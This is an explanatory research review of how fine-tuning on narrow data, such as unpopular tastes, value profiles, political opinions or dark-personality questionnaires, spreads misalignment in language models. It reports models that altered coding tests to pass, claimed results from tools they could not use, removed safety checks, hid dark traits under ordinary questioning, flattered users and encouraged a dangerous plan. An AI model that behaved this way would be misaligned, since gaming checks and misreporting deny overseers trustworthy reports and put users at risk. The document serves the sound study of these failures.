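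OpenAI's cheating experiment used harmless programming tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family using rewards from a weak grader, which did not detect when the model altered the tests its code had to pass. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking, since the model gets the reward without doing the task. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of such cheating.

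| Training data | Model and number of examples | Result on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4.1 | 15.9% misaligned |
| Unpopular tastes | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5,000 | 5.9% misaligned |
| Scatological answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 200 | 4.5% misaligned |
| Scatological answers | GPT-4.1-nano, 200 | Harmful answers rare, but above the control |
| Profanity | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 2,000 | 10 of the 75 worst-rated answers clearly malicious |
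| Cheating on coding tests | GPT-4o and an o3-mini model | 0% misaligned |

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) reported the two middle rates for Llama in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research that describes AI failures in human terms. They repeated the experiments on taste and excrement to see how much misalignment harmless but unusual data could produce.

Taken at face value, the results in the table refute a strict harm hypothesis, but each has a weakness. Woodruff drew the unpopular tastes from those that misaligned models had already expressed. They were well suited to testing whether the connection between such tastes and misalignment runs both ways, but they don't represent unpopular tastes in general. An unpopular taste chosen at random might have much less effect.

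The profanity result depends heavily on the grader, which marked down answers for swearing even after megasilverfist told it to ignore tone. It gave the lowest possible score to a friendly answer that swore while trying to find out what was boring the user. The count of 10 malicious answers comes from reading the 75 worst-rated ones by hand, and a model trained on the polite originals gave none. So there was some real malice, but much less than the automatic scores implied. *megasilverfist's Shortform* reports that the profanity models had shifted along a different internal direction from other misaligned models, which fits the impression that training on profanity had produced a rude character rather than an evil one.

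The 0% for cheating understates the problem. Both models became more likely to claim results from tools they could not use, and to remove safety checks when that helped them meet a goal. The toxic persona feature also became more active in GPT-4o. The models had learned a broader dishonesty that the usual questions about dinner guests and world rule don't detect. Paulo and colleagues also cite work in which training on reward hacking did make models generally misaligned. Cheating may not belong in the harmless group anyway, because it deceives whoever relies on the tests.

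### How much comes from fine-tuning itself

The erosion hypothesis might explain rates as low as 4.5% to 6%. Evans, commenting on Bostock's post, noted that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions. Gupta and colleagues add that another group found a rate of only 4.0% after training on insecure code. This could mean that harmless but odd data is as dangerous as insecure code, or that small models give a few percent of bad answers after almost any unusual training.

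The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how the answers are graded. Gupta and colleagues regraded the same answers from the model with unpopular tastes, changing the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so a difference of a few percentage points between two studies means very little.

Incoherence is another complication, because a model that often gives incoherent answers may also give some bad advice by accident. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from each model, of which 918 (77%) were coherent after training on tastes and 1,039 (87%) after training on excrement. The rest were too incoherent to count.

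Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on material written by people: insecure functions from real software projects, wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and general questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules. This bad material produced only slightly more misalignment than good human-written material of similar kinds, and not consistently. Misalignment rose and fell with incoherence. Among versions of the model with less than 5% incoherent answers, the misalignment score was below 1% for every data set. The toxic persona feature was not very active either.

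This is hard to explain by harm alone, because insecure code written by people should be as harmful as insecure code written by a model. One reason for the difference may be that people mostly make such mistakes by accident, so the examples show little malice. Another may be that human writing differs from the model's own. When GPT-4o made light edits to the answers, often hard to notice, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The researchers don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause real emergent misalignment. A user's contemptuous messages would be that kind of data, and training on them directly might also make the model incoherent.

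But erosion can't explain the differences between data sets of the same size and form. Good advice, popular tastes and ordinary answers to Bostock's questions all involved further training but did less damage than their counterparts. One could reply that unusual answers force larger changes in the model, and Bostock's data supports this at first. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training answers, began at about 6 for the scatological examples and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and both ended near 1.

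*Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a follow-up by another researcher, makes that reply harder to defend. The researcher rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that the farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilizing itself. These answers are even stranger, and the loss began at about 7, but the tuned model was less misaligned than the one tuned on the original answers. This was one informal run on a small model, but it counts against both erosion and the idea that any departure from assistant norms is equally risky.

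### What spreads when nothing is harmful

The departure hypothesis combines two claims: that a departure learned in one setting will appear in others, and that it will become harmful when it does. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested only the first claim in an artificial experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained a small model from scratch on meaningless sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last step in a sequence or the first. The model was trained to give one of these everywhere, then fine-tuned to give the other on a single task in a single domain.

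The second kind of answer also became more common elsewhere. Neither answer was safer or more correct, so a departure from a trained default can spread without any harm in the data. The experiment can't show whether such a departure would lead to cruelty, because its sequences have no meaning. In a real language model, that presumably depends on what else is associated with the departure in the pretraining text. For example, people who announce unpopular tastes may often be provocateurs, but people who say that a litter box is undivided awareness are rarely violent.

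Askin and colleagues also found that bad behavior in ordinary language models spreads more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries in medicine, finance or sports. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one field gave harmful tutoring in the others, but was less affected when asked for a critique. Bad behavior spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

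### Norms from before 1931

If a departure from norms is risky because of what the pretraining text associates with it, a model with different pretraining text should react to different examples. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that could test this. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text written before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, its makers used etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing manuals of the time to teach it to follow instructions.

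A secondhand report from October 2026 says that Talkie became broadly misaligned only when its training data suited its period. This is not an established finding, but if it holds up, broad misalignment depends on whether the model can recognize an answer as bad, not on whether a present-day reader can. A model that has never read about programmers could not infer anything about a programmer's character from undisclosed flaws in code. The result would also be evidence against the erosion explanation, because modern examples should wear away earlier training as effectively as old ones.

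Talkie may simply have failed to learn much from the modern examples. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that Talkie had difficulty even with fill-in-the-blank questions. Talkie's norms are also not purely historical, because its makers used another language model to judge its answers in the last stage of training.

The need for period-appropriate data also doesn't show whether harm or departure from norms drives the spread, because a model has to understand an answer to recognize either. Tuning models on contempt for the poor might help settle the question, since such contempt was presumably more respectable in some of the books Talkie learned from than it is in a modern assistant's training. If departure from norms drives the spread, this tuning should do less damage in Talkie than in a modern model, whereas if harm drives it, the difference should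 be small.

### The contemptuous user and the harmless eccentric

None of the three hypotheses holds in its simple form. Erosion probably causes a low background rate of misalignment, which is higher in small or incoherent models. Harm in the training examples has a stronger effect than departure from norms. GPT-4.1's misalignment rate reached about 50% after training on insecure code and 15.9% after training on unpopular tastes. But misalignment can occur without harmful examples, and departure from norms doesn't always cause it. A version of the persona explanation fits best, in which an unusual answer is risky to the extent that it suggests a person who is hostile to others or enjoys flouting their norms.

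That account can explain almost any result afterwards, so it needs predictions made in advance. One reader of Woodruff's post proposed training a model to admit its unpopular tastes with embarrassment. If the danger comes from being provocative, this version should cause less misalignment. Another reader suggested looking at unpopular but well-meant opinions, such as the view that young people should not simply follow their passion when choosing a career. Keeping such opinions would indicate that a misaligned model tends toward unpopular views, while dropping them would indicate that it tends toward harmful ones.

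Tuning a model toward the values of the user who despises the poor is risky whichever explanation is right, because the examples endorse harm to other people, break the norm of politeness, and suggest a hostile character. The main reason for hope is that the assistant in these examples doesn't mislead its user, as it did when it gave bad advice or wrote insecure code without disclosing it. Askin and colleagues' results also suggest that the user's other requests deserve most concern when they resemble the training conversations in form. If those conversations are mostly advice and opinions, the question about a headache resembles them, although it has nothing to do with poverty.

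A user might think concrete parking garages are the most beautiful buildings in the world and want an assistant that agrees. Woodruff's experiment found a real effect from almost exactly this kind of value, although the harm hypothesis implies that it is safe. The developer can get a rough warning by asking an already misaligned model about architecture. If it also favors parking garages, the taste may be one that models associate with a bad character. To measure how much of any misalignment comes from the taste itself, the developer can compare the assistant with a second copy trained on the same number of conversations praising popular buildings.

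A person should also read the answers that the automatic grader marks as misaligned, because some may be strange rather than harmful. For example, a grader that gives low scores to friendly swearing might well rate an assistant as a threat to humanity for saying that, as ruler of the world, it would build parking garages everywhere.

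## Tuning toward value profiles and ideologies

Researchers train models on insecure code or scatological farming advice to learn why misalignment spreads, but customers are more likely to want an assistant with a recognizable outlook, such as respect for tradition or faith in free markets. Several groups have tuned models toward such outlooks and looked for side effects. Their findings mostly concern the models' other opinions or their willingness to help with harmful requests. There is much less evidence on whether the models mistreat their own users, which would be the clearest sign of broad misalignment.

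### Ten values and 154 profiles

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which describes what people care about in terms of ten values in four groups:

- **Openness to change:** self-direction (independent thought), stimulation (excitement and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure).
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement (personal success) and power (status and control over others).
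- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition.
- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature).

A value profile rates each value from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers made 14 extreme profiles. Ten rate a single value 6 and everything else 1, and the other four do the same for a group of values. For each extreme profile, they found the ten most similar respondents in the European Social Survey, which added 140 realistic profiles.

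The researchers trained a separate adapter on Llama-2 7B for each profile, in two stages. The model first learned to write arguments that fit the profile on social issues, using more than 8,000 arguments labeled with the values they appeal to. It then learned to predict how strongly it should agree with statements about values. On a standard values questionnaire, the tuned models came closer to their target profiles than a model given the profile only in its prompt.

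To measure toxicity, Choi and colleagues had each model complete 3,000 unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic text. They counted a sentence as toxic if an automatic classifier flagged at least one of ten completions. In a second test, the models completed sentences about people from disfavored groups, and a classifier counted the negative portrayals. The researchers also tuned Llama-2 on four datasets unrelated to values.

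| Training | Sentences with a toxic completion | Negative portrayals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| None, value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Value profiles (average of 154 models) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |

Value tuning nearly doubled the toxicity figure. Toxic training text can't explain this, because only five of the roughly 8,000 arguments scored above 50% for toxicity and none scored above 70%. The increase in negative portrayals is weaker evidence, because every control dataset also increased them, and training on dialogue summaries increased them more than value tuning did.

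The rise in toxicity may not be emergent misalignment, even though harmless training text led to toxic output. The 30.9% is an average over all the profiles, including those that put kindness first, so it doesn't show that any particular value is responsible. The training arguments concern disputed social issues, and learning to write them may have made the model sound more like people quarreling online. One of the toxic completions in the paper, from a model tuned toward self-direction, is a burst of swearing about a rock band's lyrics, which is crude but doesn't show ill will toward anyone. Completion length may also matter. In the paper's example, the models tuned on instructions and grammar finish the sentence in a few words, which leaves little room for anything toxic.

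Llama-2 also dates from 2023, and the effect may be smaller in newer and larger models. Choi and colleagues repeated the test of negative portrayals on two versions of Google's Gemma-3, using 56 of the profiles. Value tuning raised the rate from 6.8% to 19.6% in the version with one billion parameters, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the one with 27 billion. They did not repeat the toxicity test.

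### Which harms go with which values

Choi and colleagues then gave the 154 Llama-2 models 1,030 harmful requests from two standard test sets and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They used regression to estimate how the share of harmful answers in each category varied with the weight a model's profile gave to each value.

| Value | More harmful answers about | Fewer harmful answers about |
|---|---|---|
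| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
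| Security | | Financial advice, including on illegal schemes |

The researchers conclude that a value-tuned model tends to behave like a person with the same values, citing psychological studies that link, for example, hedonism to delinquency. On this reading, the harm comes from the value itself. A generally malicious model would do worse in every category, but these models did worse in some and better in others. Of the ten values, power is the closest to contempt for the poor, and models tuned toward it demeaned other people but helped less with deception and violence.

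However, part of the pattern probably comes from the arguments in the training set. Many of the arguments that appeal to power are for preventing violence, and in one of the debates that involve stimulation, the argument is for being strict with people who commit crimes. A different set of arguments might have made a model tuned toward power more violent. The researchers also say the link between universalism and deception is hard to explain. Ten values and 25 categories of harm give 250 possible correlations, so a few would look significant by chance.

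The correlations also compare tuned models with one another, not with the untuned Llama-2. For three categories of harm, the paper gives harmfulness scores on a 1-to-5 scale for both the untuned model and the models tuned toward the value most closely linked to that harm. The tuned models scored slightly lower each time, for example 3.43 against 3.51 for deception. The untuned model is a poor stand-in for a modern assistant because it already complied with so many harmful requests that tuning could do little to make it less cautious.

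### Values that move together

Schwartz's values describe what a person wants from life, and a model's answers may not reveal such goals. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) instead define a value as a trait that a reader can see in a text. They chose 15: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalization, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humor, justice, discretion, deception and violence.

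The researchers took their training data from four public collections that pair each question with two competing answers. They used a language model to list the values each answer expressed. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and trained a model to prefer that answer. They did this with adapters on eight open models from three families, some of them finished assistants and others at earlier stages of training. In most tests they also used a system prompt to request the value. They then had the models respond to 6,360 writing requests on 212 political issues and listed the values in the responses.

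Training clearly spilled over into traits it did not target. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. Most of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the spillover is unsurprising. Empathy, understanding and respect also appeared regardless of the target, probably because assistants express them by default.

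The two harmful values, by contrast, rarely appeared even with both training and the prompt. Deception appeared in about 9% of the answers and violence in about 3%. Finished assistants trained for deception most often expressed transparency and accountability, nearly the opposite of the target. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier safety training prevailed. The violence set was also the smallest, with 637 pairs, but a lack of data doesn't fully explain the results, since justice had about 3,600 pairs and appeared in half of the answers, while curiosity had more than 15,000 and appeared in 14%.

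This resistance may not protect an assistant tuned for a contemptuous user. The training mostly reused answers written for ordinary assistants and barely changed the finished models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average target value appeared in 2.8% of answers before training, 4.3% after it, and 21.5% once the system prompt was added. Training on answers written to be contemptuous could have a much stronger effect.

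### Safer, but more flattering

Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models tuned toward empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more of them than the original models did, and models tuned toward violence or deception refused fewer. Tuning toward creativity, which the researchers had classed as neutral, reduced refusals the most. They don't explain why, but a model that tries to be creative may treat a harmful instruction as a writing exercise. Developers therefore can't assume that tuning toward a value is safe because the value sounds pleasant.

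These results concern compliance with harmful requests, so they don't show broad misalignment. They still give some evidence about whether traits spread beyond what was trained, because the training pairs for the positive values did not come only from safety datasets. If tuning toward empathy can make a model refuse more often, good traits may spread from narrow training as bad ones do.

Tuning toward any of the 15 values also made models express more empathy toward the user and give more validation on a test of human-like behavior in conversation. Validation here means affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate. Models tuned toward humor claimed to have bodies. The researchers conclude that value tuning makes models more sycophantic. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because the test doesn't measure whether a model agrees with false claims. Scores on TruthfulQA,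 which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, barely changed for one finished assistant and rose for the other two.

The rise in validation is still a concern for personalization. If tuning an assistant toward a user's contempt for the poor also makes it more validating on other subjects, it may question the user's plans about money or health less often. That would be worse than the user wanted, but the problem would be excessive agreement rather than hostility.

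### From tax policy to criminal justice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of opinions that a business might plausibly want its assistant to hold. For their main experiment, they had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 technical economics questions in three ways: from a free-market perspective, from one that favors government intervention, and in a balanced, textbook style. The answers are in dry academic prose and never mention parties or politicians. The researchers call the models trained on these answers Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced.

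Tuning on 100 short answers about music produced Music-Right, which favors country. A different set of 100 produced Music-Left, which favors pop, indie and hip-hop. Another model, HR-DEI-Focus, was tuned on 50 pieces of workplace advice that emphasize diversity and systemic causes. All of the data passed OpenAI's moderation check.

The researchers then asked the models about subjects absent from the training data. A second copy of GPT-4.1 graded the political lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). The shift on a question is the change in the average grade over repeated answers:

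shift = (mean score after tuning) − (mean score before tuning)

A negative shift is a move to the right. A topic's shift is the average over all its questions. On criminal justice, for example, the original GPT-4.1 scored about 0.65 and Econ-Right shifted by −0.32, to about 0.33.

| Topic | Econ-Right | Econ-Balanced | Econ-Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
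| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Fine-tuning on opinions about taxes changed the model's opinions about prisons, medicine and shopping, but hardly affected its answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. After fine-tuning on only 50 examples, HR-DEI-Focus moved about 90% as far left as Econ-Left. Putting a few of the economics answers in the prompt usually had a weaker effect than fine-tuning on them.

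Judges from three other model families gave almost the same pattern, so the shifts don't depend on the grader. When the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, the original chose the left-leaning one 70% of the time, Econ-Right 42% and Econ-Left 86%. The size of the shift varies by model. In Gemma-3 12B, Econ-Right moved by only −0.04 on average and Econ-Left by +0.09, and tuning on the balanced answers moved the model further right than tuning on the free-market ones.

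Related work suggests that models' opinions on different political topics are partly stored together. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuning small open models on one political topic changes their stance on others, and traces this to a shared set of "political neurons". We would expect the same result under the persona explanation, since people who favor low taxes also tend to favor tougher criminal sentences.

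These shifts therefore go beyond what the developer wanted but stay within the range of ordinary political opinion. A customer who asked for free-market economics might be annoyed to get conservative views on prisons as well, but an assistant with those views isn't misaligned in the way a deceptive one is.

### Extreme answers

Some of the tuned models went beyond ordinary opinion. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that invite hard-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 that invite hard-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). In another 40 prompts, a user described a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and the grader scored how firmly the model pushed back.

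| Model | Extremity, hard-right prompts | Extremity, hard-left prompts | Pushback on dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| HR-DEI-Focus | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Econ-Right's extremity score on hard-right prompts tripled, but Econ-Balanced, which was trained on textbook answers, got the same score. Econ-Right's score also rose on hard-left prompts, which a right-wing ideology can't explain. The grading scale may account for much of this. The grader measures how strongly an answer resists the extreme view, so a neutral or evasive answer scores about 0.5. A model that had learned to discuss everything in detached academic prose could score 0.28 without endorsing anything.

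Ideology probably still plays some part. When the hard-right prompts were rerun with five answers each, Econ-Right scored 0.40, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and the untuned model 0.14. Some answers were also far from neutral. When asked what it thought about Black people, Econ-Right attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, Econ-Left argued that real redistribution usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Econ-Left's answer is weaker evidence because the prompt asked for an argument.

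Neutral prose can't explain Music-Right's result of 0.65. When asked an open question about Jewish people, this model made a false claim about their share of seats in Congress and cited it as proof of their power. Antisemitism doesn't follow from a preference for country music. The political models also gave extreme answers when people had written the training text. After fine-tuning on 147 published questions and answers from conservative and libertarian think tanks, 24.7% of GPT-4.1's answers to the extreme prompts scored at least 0.7, compared with 0.4% before. For left-leaning think tanks, the figure after fine-tuning was 5.1%.

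The last column of the table is the most relevant to broad misalignment, because those prompts give the model a chance to harm its own user. Most of the political models pushed back about as firmly as the original or more so. Even Music-Right, with its hostility to minorities, pushed back only slightly less. One would expect roughly this from a character who is bigoted toward outsiders but means well by the user. The one clear exception was a version of Econ-Right trained on 62 practical business answers, which scored 0.51. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so this result could be due to chance.

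Two models trained on answers about food safety also pushed back less than the original. The one trained on false, pseudoscientific answers scored 0.10 and encouraged a user who had stopped taking insulin. The one trained on accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine scored 0.58. These models harmed users on a subject close to their training data, as the distance account predicts. The second result also shows that the tone of training answers can make a model less safe even when the answers are true.

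### Country music and sports teams

Music-Right had the most innocent-looking data of the political models and gave the most extreme answers to hard-right prompts. One reason may be that its examples are short, conversational opinions, like answers to questions about what the model thinks of a group of people, while the economics examples are long and technical. Another may be that the music answers express more than taste. One answer about songs for children recommends some whose lyrics "aren't filthy", which suggests disapproval of other music and perhaps of the people who like it.

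The models evidently recognize the cultural associations. Graham and colleagues had six models from different companies grade the music answers for political lean without seeing the labels. The models often called an answer neutral, but when they chose a side, they agreed with the researchers 91% of the time. Country music therefore differs from Woodruff's unpopular tastes, which most people dislike whatever their politics. It is also popular, so Music-Right's behavior can't be a reaction to an eccentric taste.

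In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer teams from the coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and showed no clear liberal or conservative lean.

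Fine-tuning itself may cause some of the political shift seen after value tuning. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tuned models on ordinary language tasks such as summarization and classification, and found that their scores on political tests changed significantly. So a shift after value tuning is hard to attribute to the values without a comparison model trained on similar but neutral data.

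Graham and colleagues provide that comparison. On the Political Compass, a public questionnaire that runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on economic questions, the original GPT-4.1 scored −8.4. Econ-Right moved to −4.0, but Econ-Balanced moved slightly further, to −3.5, so the change can't be attributed to the free-market opinions. Music-Right reached +3.4, and on the questionnaire's second scale, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, it moved from −8.1 to +6.1. Its closest match on a German voting-advice test was the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. Music-Right's changes are large enough that they are hard to attribute to fine-tuning alone.

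### Deception and power-seeking

None of these studies tested whether its value-tuned models deceive their users or seek power for themselves. Choi and colleagues' deception category consists of requests for help deceiving other people. Arora and colleagues counted deceptive traits only in essays and poems on political issues, where a model has little to gain by lying to the user. Graham and colleagues used the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment only to check whether examples of insecure code in a prompt cause misalignment, not to test Econ-Right or Music-Right.

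Power-seeking answers need careful interpretation when a model has a political ideology. A hard-left model that recommends one-party rule may only be applying the values it was given, like the contemptuous assistant with its plans for ruling the world. A better test would be whether the model would accept being shut down or would hide a mistake from its developers, because neither ideology gives it a reason to resist control over itself.

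The contract summary would work as the test for deception, since politics is irrelevant to it. Music-Right is the obvious model to start with, because it became hostile to whole groups while still mostly discouraging users from dangerous plans. Graham and colleagues have released their training data and test prompts, but not the tuned models, so another group could train a new copy of Music-Right and run both tests.

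## Tuning toward cruelty or a hateful persona

Preferring free markets or country music doesn't mean endorsing cruelty, so models tuned toward those preferences are only indirect evidence about an assistant that shares its user's contempt. More direct evidence comes from experiments that tuned models toward cruel traits or the identity of a hateful person.

For *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), researchers identified 21 villains among the 95 characters in a role-play dataset and trained LLaMA-3-8B on mixtures with up to 50% villain dialogue. As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model played its roles better and its safety scores fell. But in case studies from *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), models tuned to play Stephen Hawking failed to refuse harmful requests, as did models tuned to play the Disney villain Gaston. A model that refuses less after persona training has therefore not necessarily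 learned the persona's cruelty.

### Training on personality questionnaires

Psychologists call three related traits the Dark Triad: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial behavior) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation of others). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured these traits in people, trained language models toward the same traits, and gave the people and the models several of the same tests.

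The human study had 318 participants, recruited online. They filled in the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire of 27 statements, and an empathy questionnaire that separates understanding other people's feelings from sharing them and from enjoying their pain. They also judged 20 moral dilemmas, played games of risk and strategy, and sent messages to a partner in a game where lying could benefit them. Enjoyment of other people's pain had the strongest link of any measure to the overall Dark Triad score. Among participants whose data were not used for fitting, the measures together explained 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism, they predicted worse than guessing the average.

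The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each training example paired a statement from an established questionnaire with strong agreement or disagreement, whichever indicated more of the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 examples, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64, although OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathic examples for its own models. One statement in the psychopathy questionnaire is about feeling sorry for homeless people, and the training answer rejects it, which is the answer the user who despises the poor would want from an assistant.

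The tuned models scored much higher on the Short Dark Triad, even though none of the training statements appear in it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average Machiavellianism scores rose from 2.73 in the untuned models to 4.22 in the Machiavellian models, and psychopathy scores rose from 2.16 to 3.86. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the untuned ones, so the content of the answers affected the scores, not just the fine-tuning.

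| Measure | Untuned | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding others' feelings (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying others' pain (1–5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Endorses harm that has no good justification | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
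| Honest messages that help the partner, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

The tuned models endorsed unjustified harm about twice as often as the untuned ones. They claimed to understand feelings as well as before but to care much less about them, which is also typical of people with these traits. The changes in deception were smaller and varied considerably between models and runs.

Lulla and colleagues emphasize that each kind of model resembled people with the same trait. For example, narcissistic models told the most selfish lies, and lying was also linked to narcissism in the human study. This parallel is weak, because the human measures couldn't predict narcissism in new people. The training also didn't separate the three traits, since every group of dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers targeted.

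### Self-description and conduct

The tuned models answered every test with a number or a choice between two options, so even their lies and their responses to moral dilemmas were hypothetical choices. A system prompt also told them that they were simulating personality profiles for research. Several of the Machiavellian training statements endorse lying or using people, so the deception test is closer to the training than it seems. The models had also become so specialized in short answers that they were of limited use for anything else. The experiment shows that a model trained to describe itself as callous gives callous answers to other questionnaires and dilemmas, but not how it would treat a user with an ordinary request, such as a question about a headache.

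Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found that a model's self-description can change while its choices stay the same. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by strengthening three internal features at a time. They chose one set of features by comparing the model's activations when it wrote as a manipulative person and as a kind one, and another by searching the features' labels for words such as "narcissistic".

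Both sets of features raised the model's Short Dark Triad score, from 2.56 to 3.31 with the first set and to 2.96 with the second. The researchers also gave the model 12 everyday scenarios, with choices rated from 1 (kindest) to 5 (darkest). The first set raised the average from 1.38 to 2.15. The second left it almost unchanged at 1.33, even though the model described itself as a darker character.

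Steering with the first set made the model more willing to exploit people, take credit for their work and retaliate against an insult. It still refused to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a defect from a car buyer. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms. If so, an assistant could become cruel but stay honest, as the snobbish character would.

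However, some of their other results count against that conclusion. The steered model became more willing to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected when that benefited it, and it endorsed hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Their main deception game was also uninformative, because the model gave the same answers in every condition, even when prompted to be manipulative. When the researchers let it explain its choices, it sometimes claimed to be choosing the better outcome for itself, although both options had the same payoff for it.

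Self-description can also make a model look better than it is. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, tuned on 598 answers from a dark personality, scored low on the Short Dark Triad under ordinary conditions. It scored about one point higher when the researchers assured it that the results were for internal use and that it could be honest. They interpret this as concealment, but the reassurance may instead have brought out the trained character. In either case, a developer who gave the questionnaire only under ordinary conditions would have missed the problem.

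Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with answers written in the voice of an evil character. The tuned models expressed harmful intent in free-form answers to a wide range of other prompts, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Models tuned on OpenAI's bad-advice data showed almost no misalignment by the same measure. However, the measure was more likely to count the evil-character models as misaligned, because the grader looked only for clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and ignored advice that was merely wrong.

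Su and colleagues also trained models to be sycophantic or to make things up. In tests outside the field used for training, both traits were considerably stronger than evil was. An assistant tuned for the contemptuous user learns to agree with that user as well as to scorn the poor, and the agreement may spread more readily than the cruelty.

### Spillover between 24 traits

Most of these experiments start from a few traits and test for a few others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened each of 24 traits in turn, including spitefulness, honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, and measured the effect on all the others. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which had not been trained as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They brought out the traits through both prompting and training. Unless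 otherwise noted, the figures below come from fine-tuning on 50 examples.

The researchers define spillover as the change in trait B when they elicit trait A:

*S*(A → B) = (score for B after eliciting A) − (score for B before)

To calculate each score, the researchers start with a judge model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how strongly the answers show trait B. They convert the ratings to log-odds, which gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, then average over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation. In a hypothetical case where this standard deviation is 2 and every answer starts with a rating of 10, a spillover of 0.4 would raise the ratings to about 20, and one of 1.2 would raise them to about 56.

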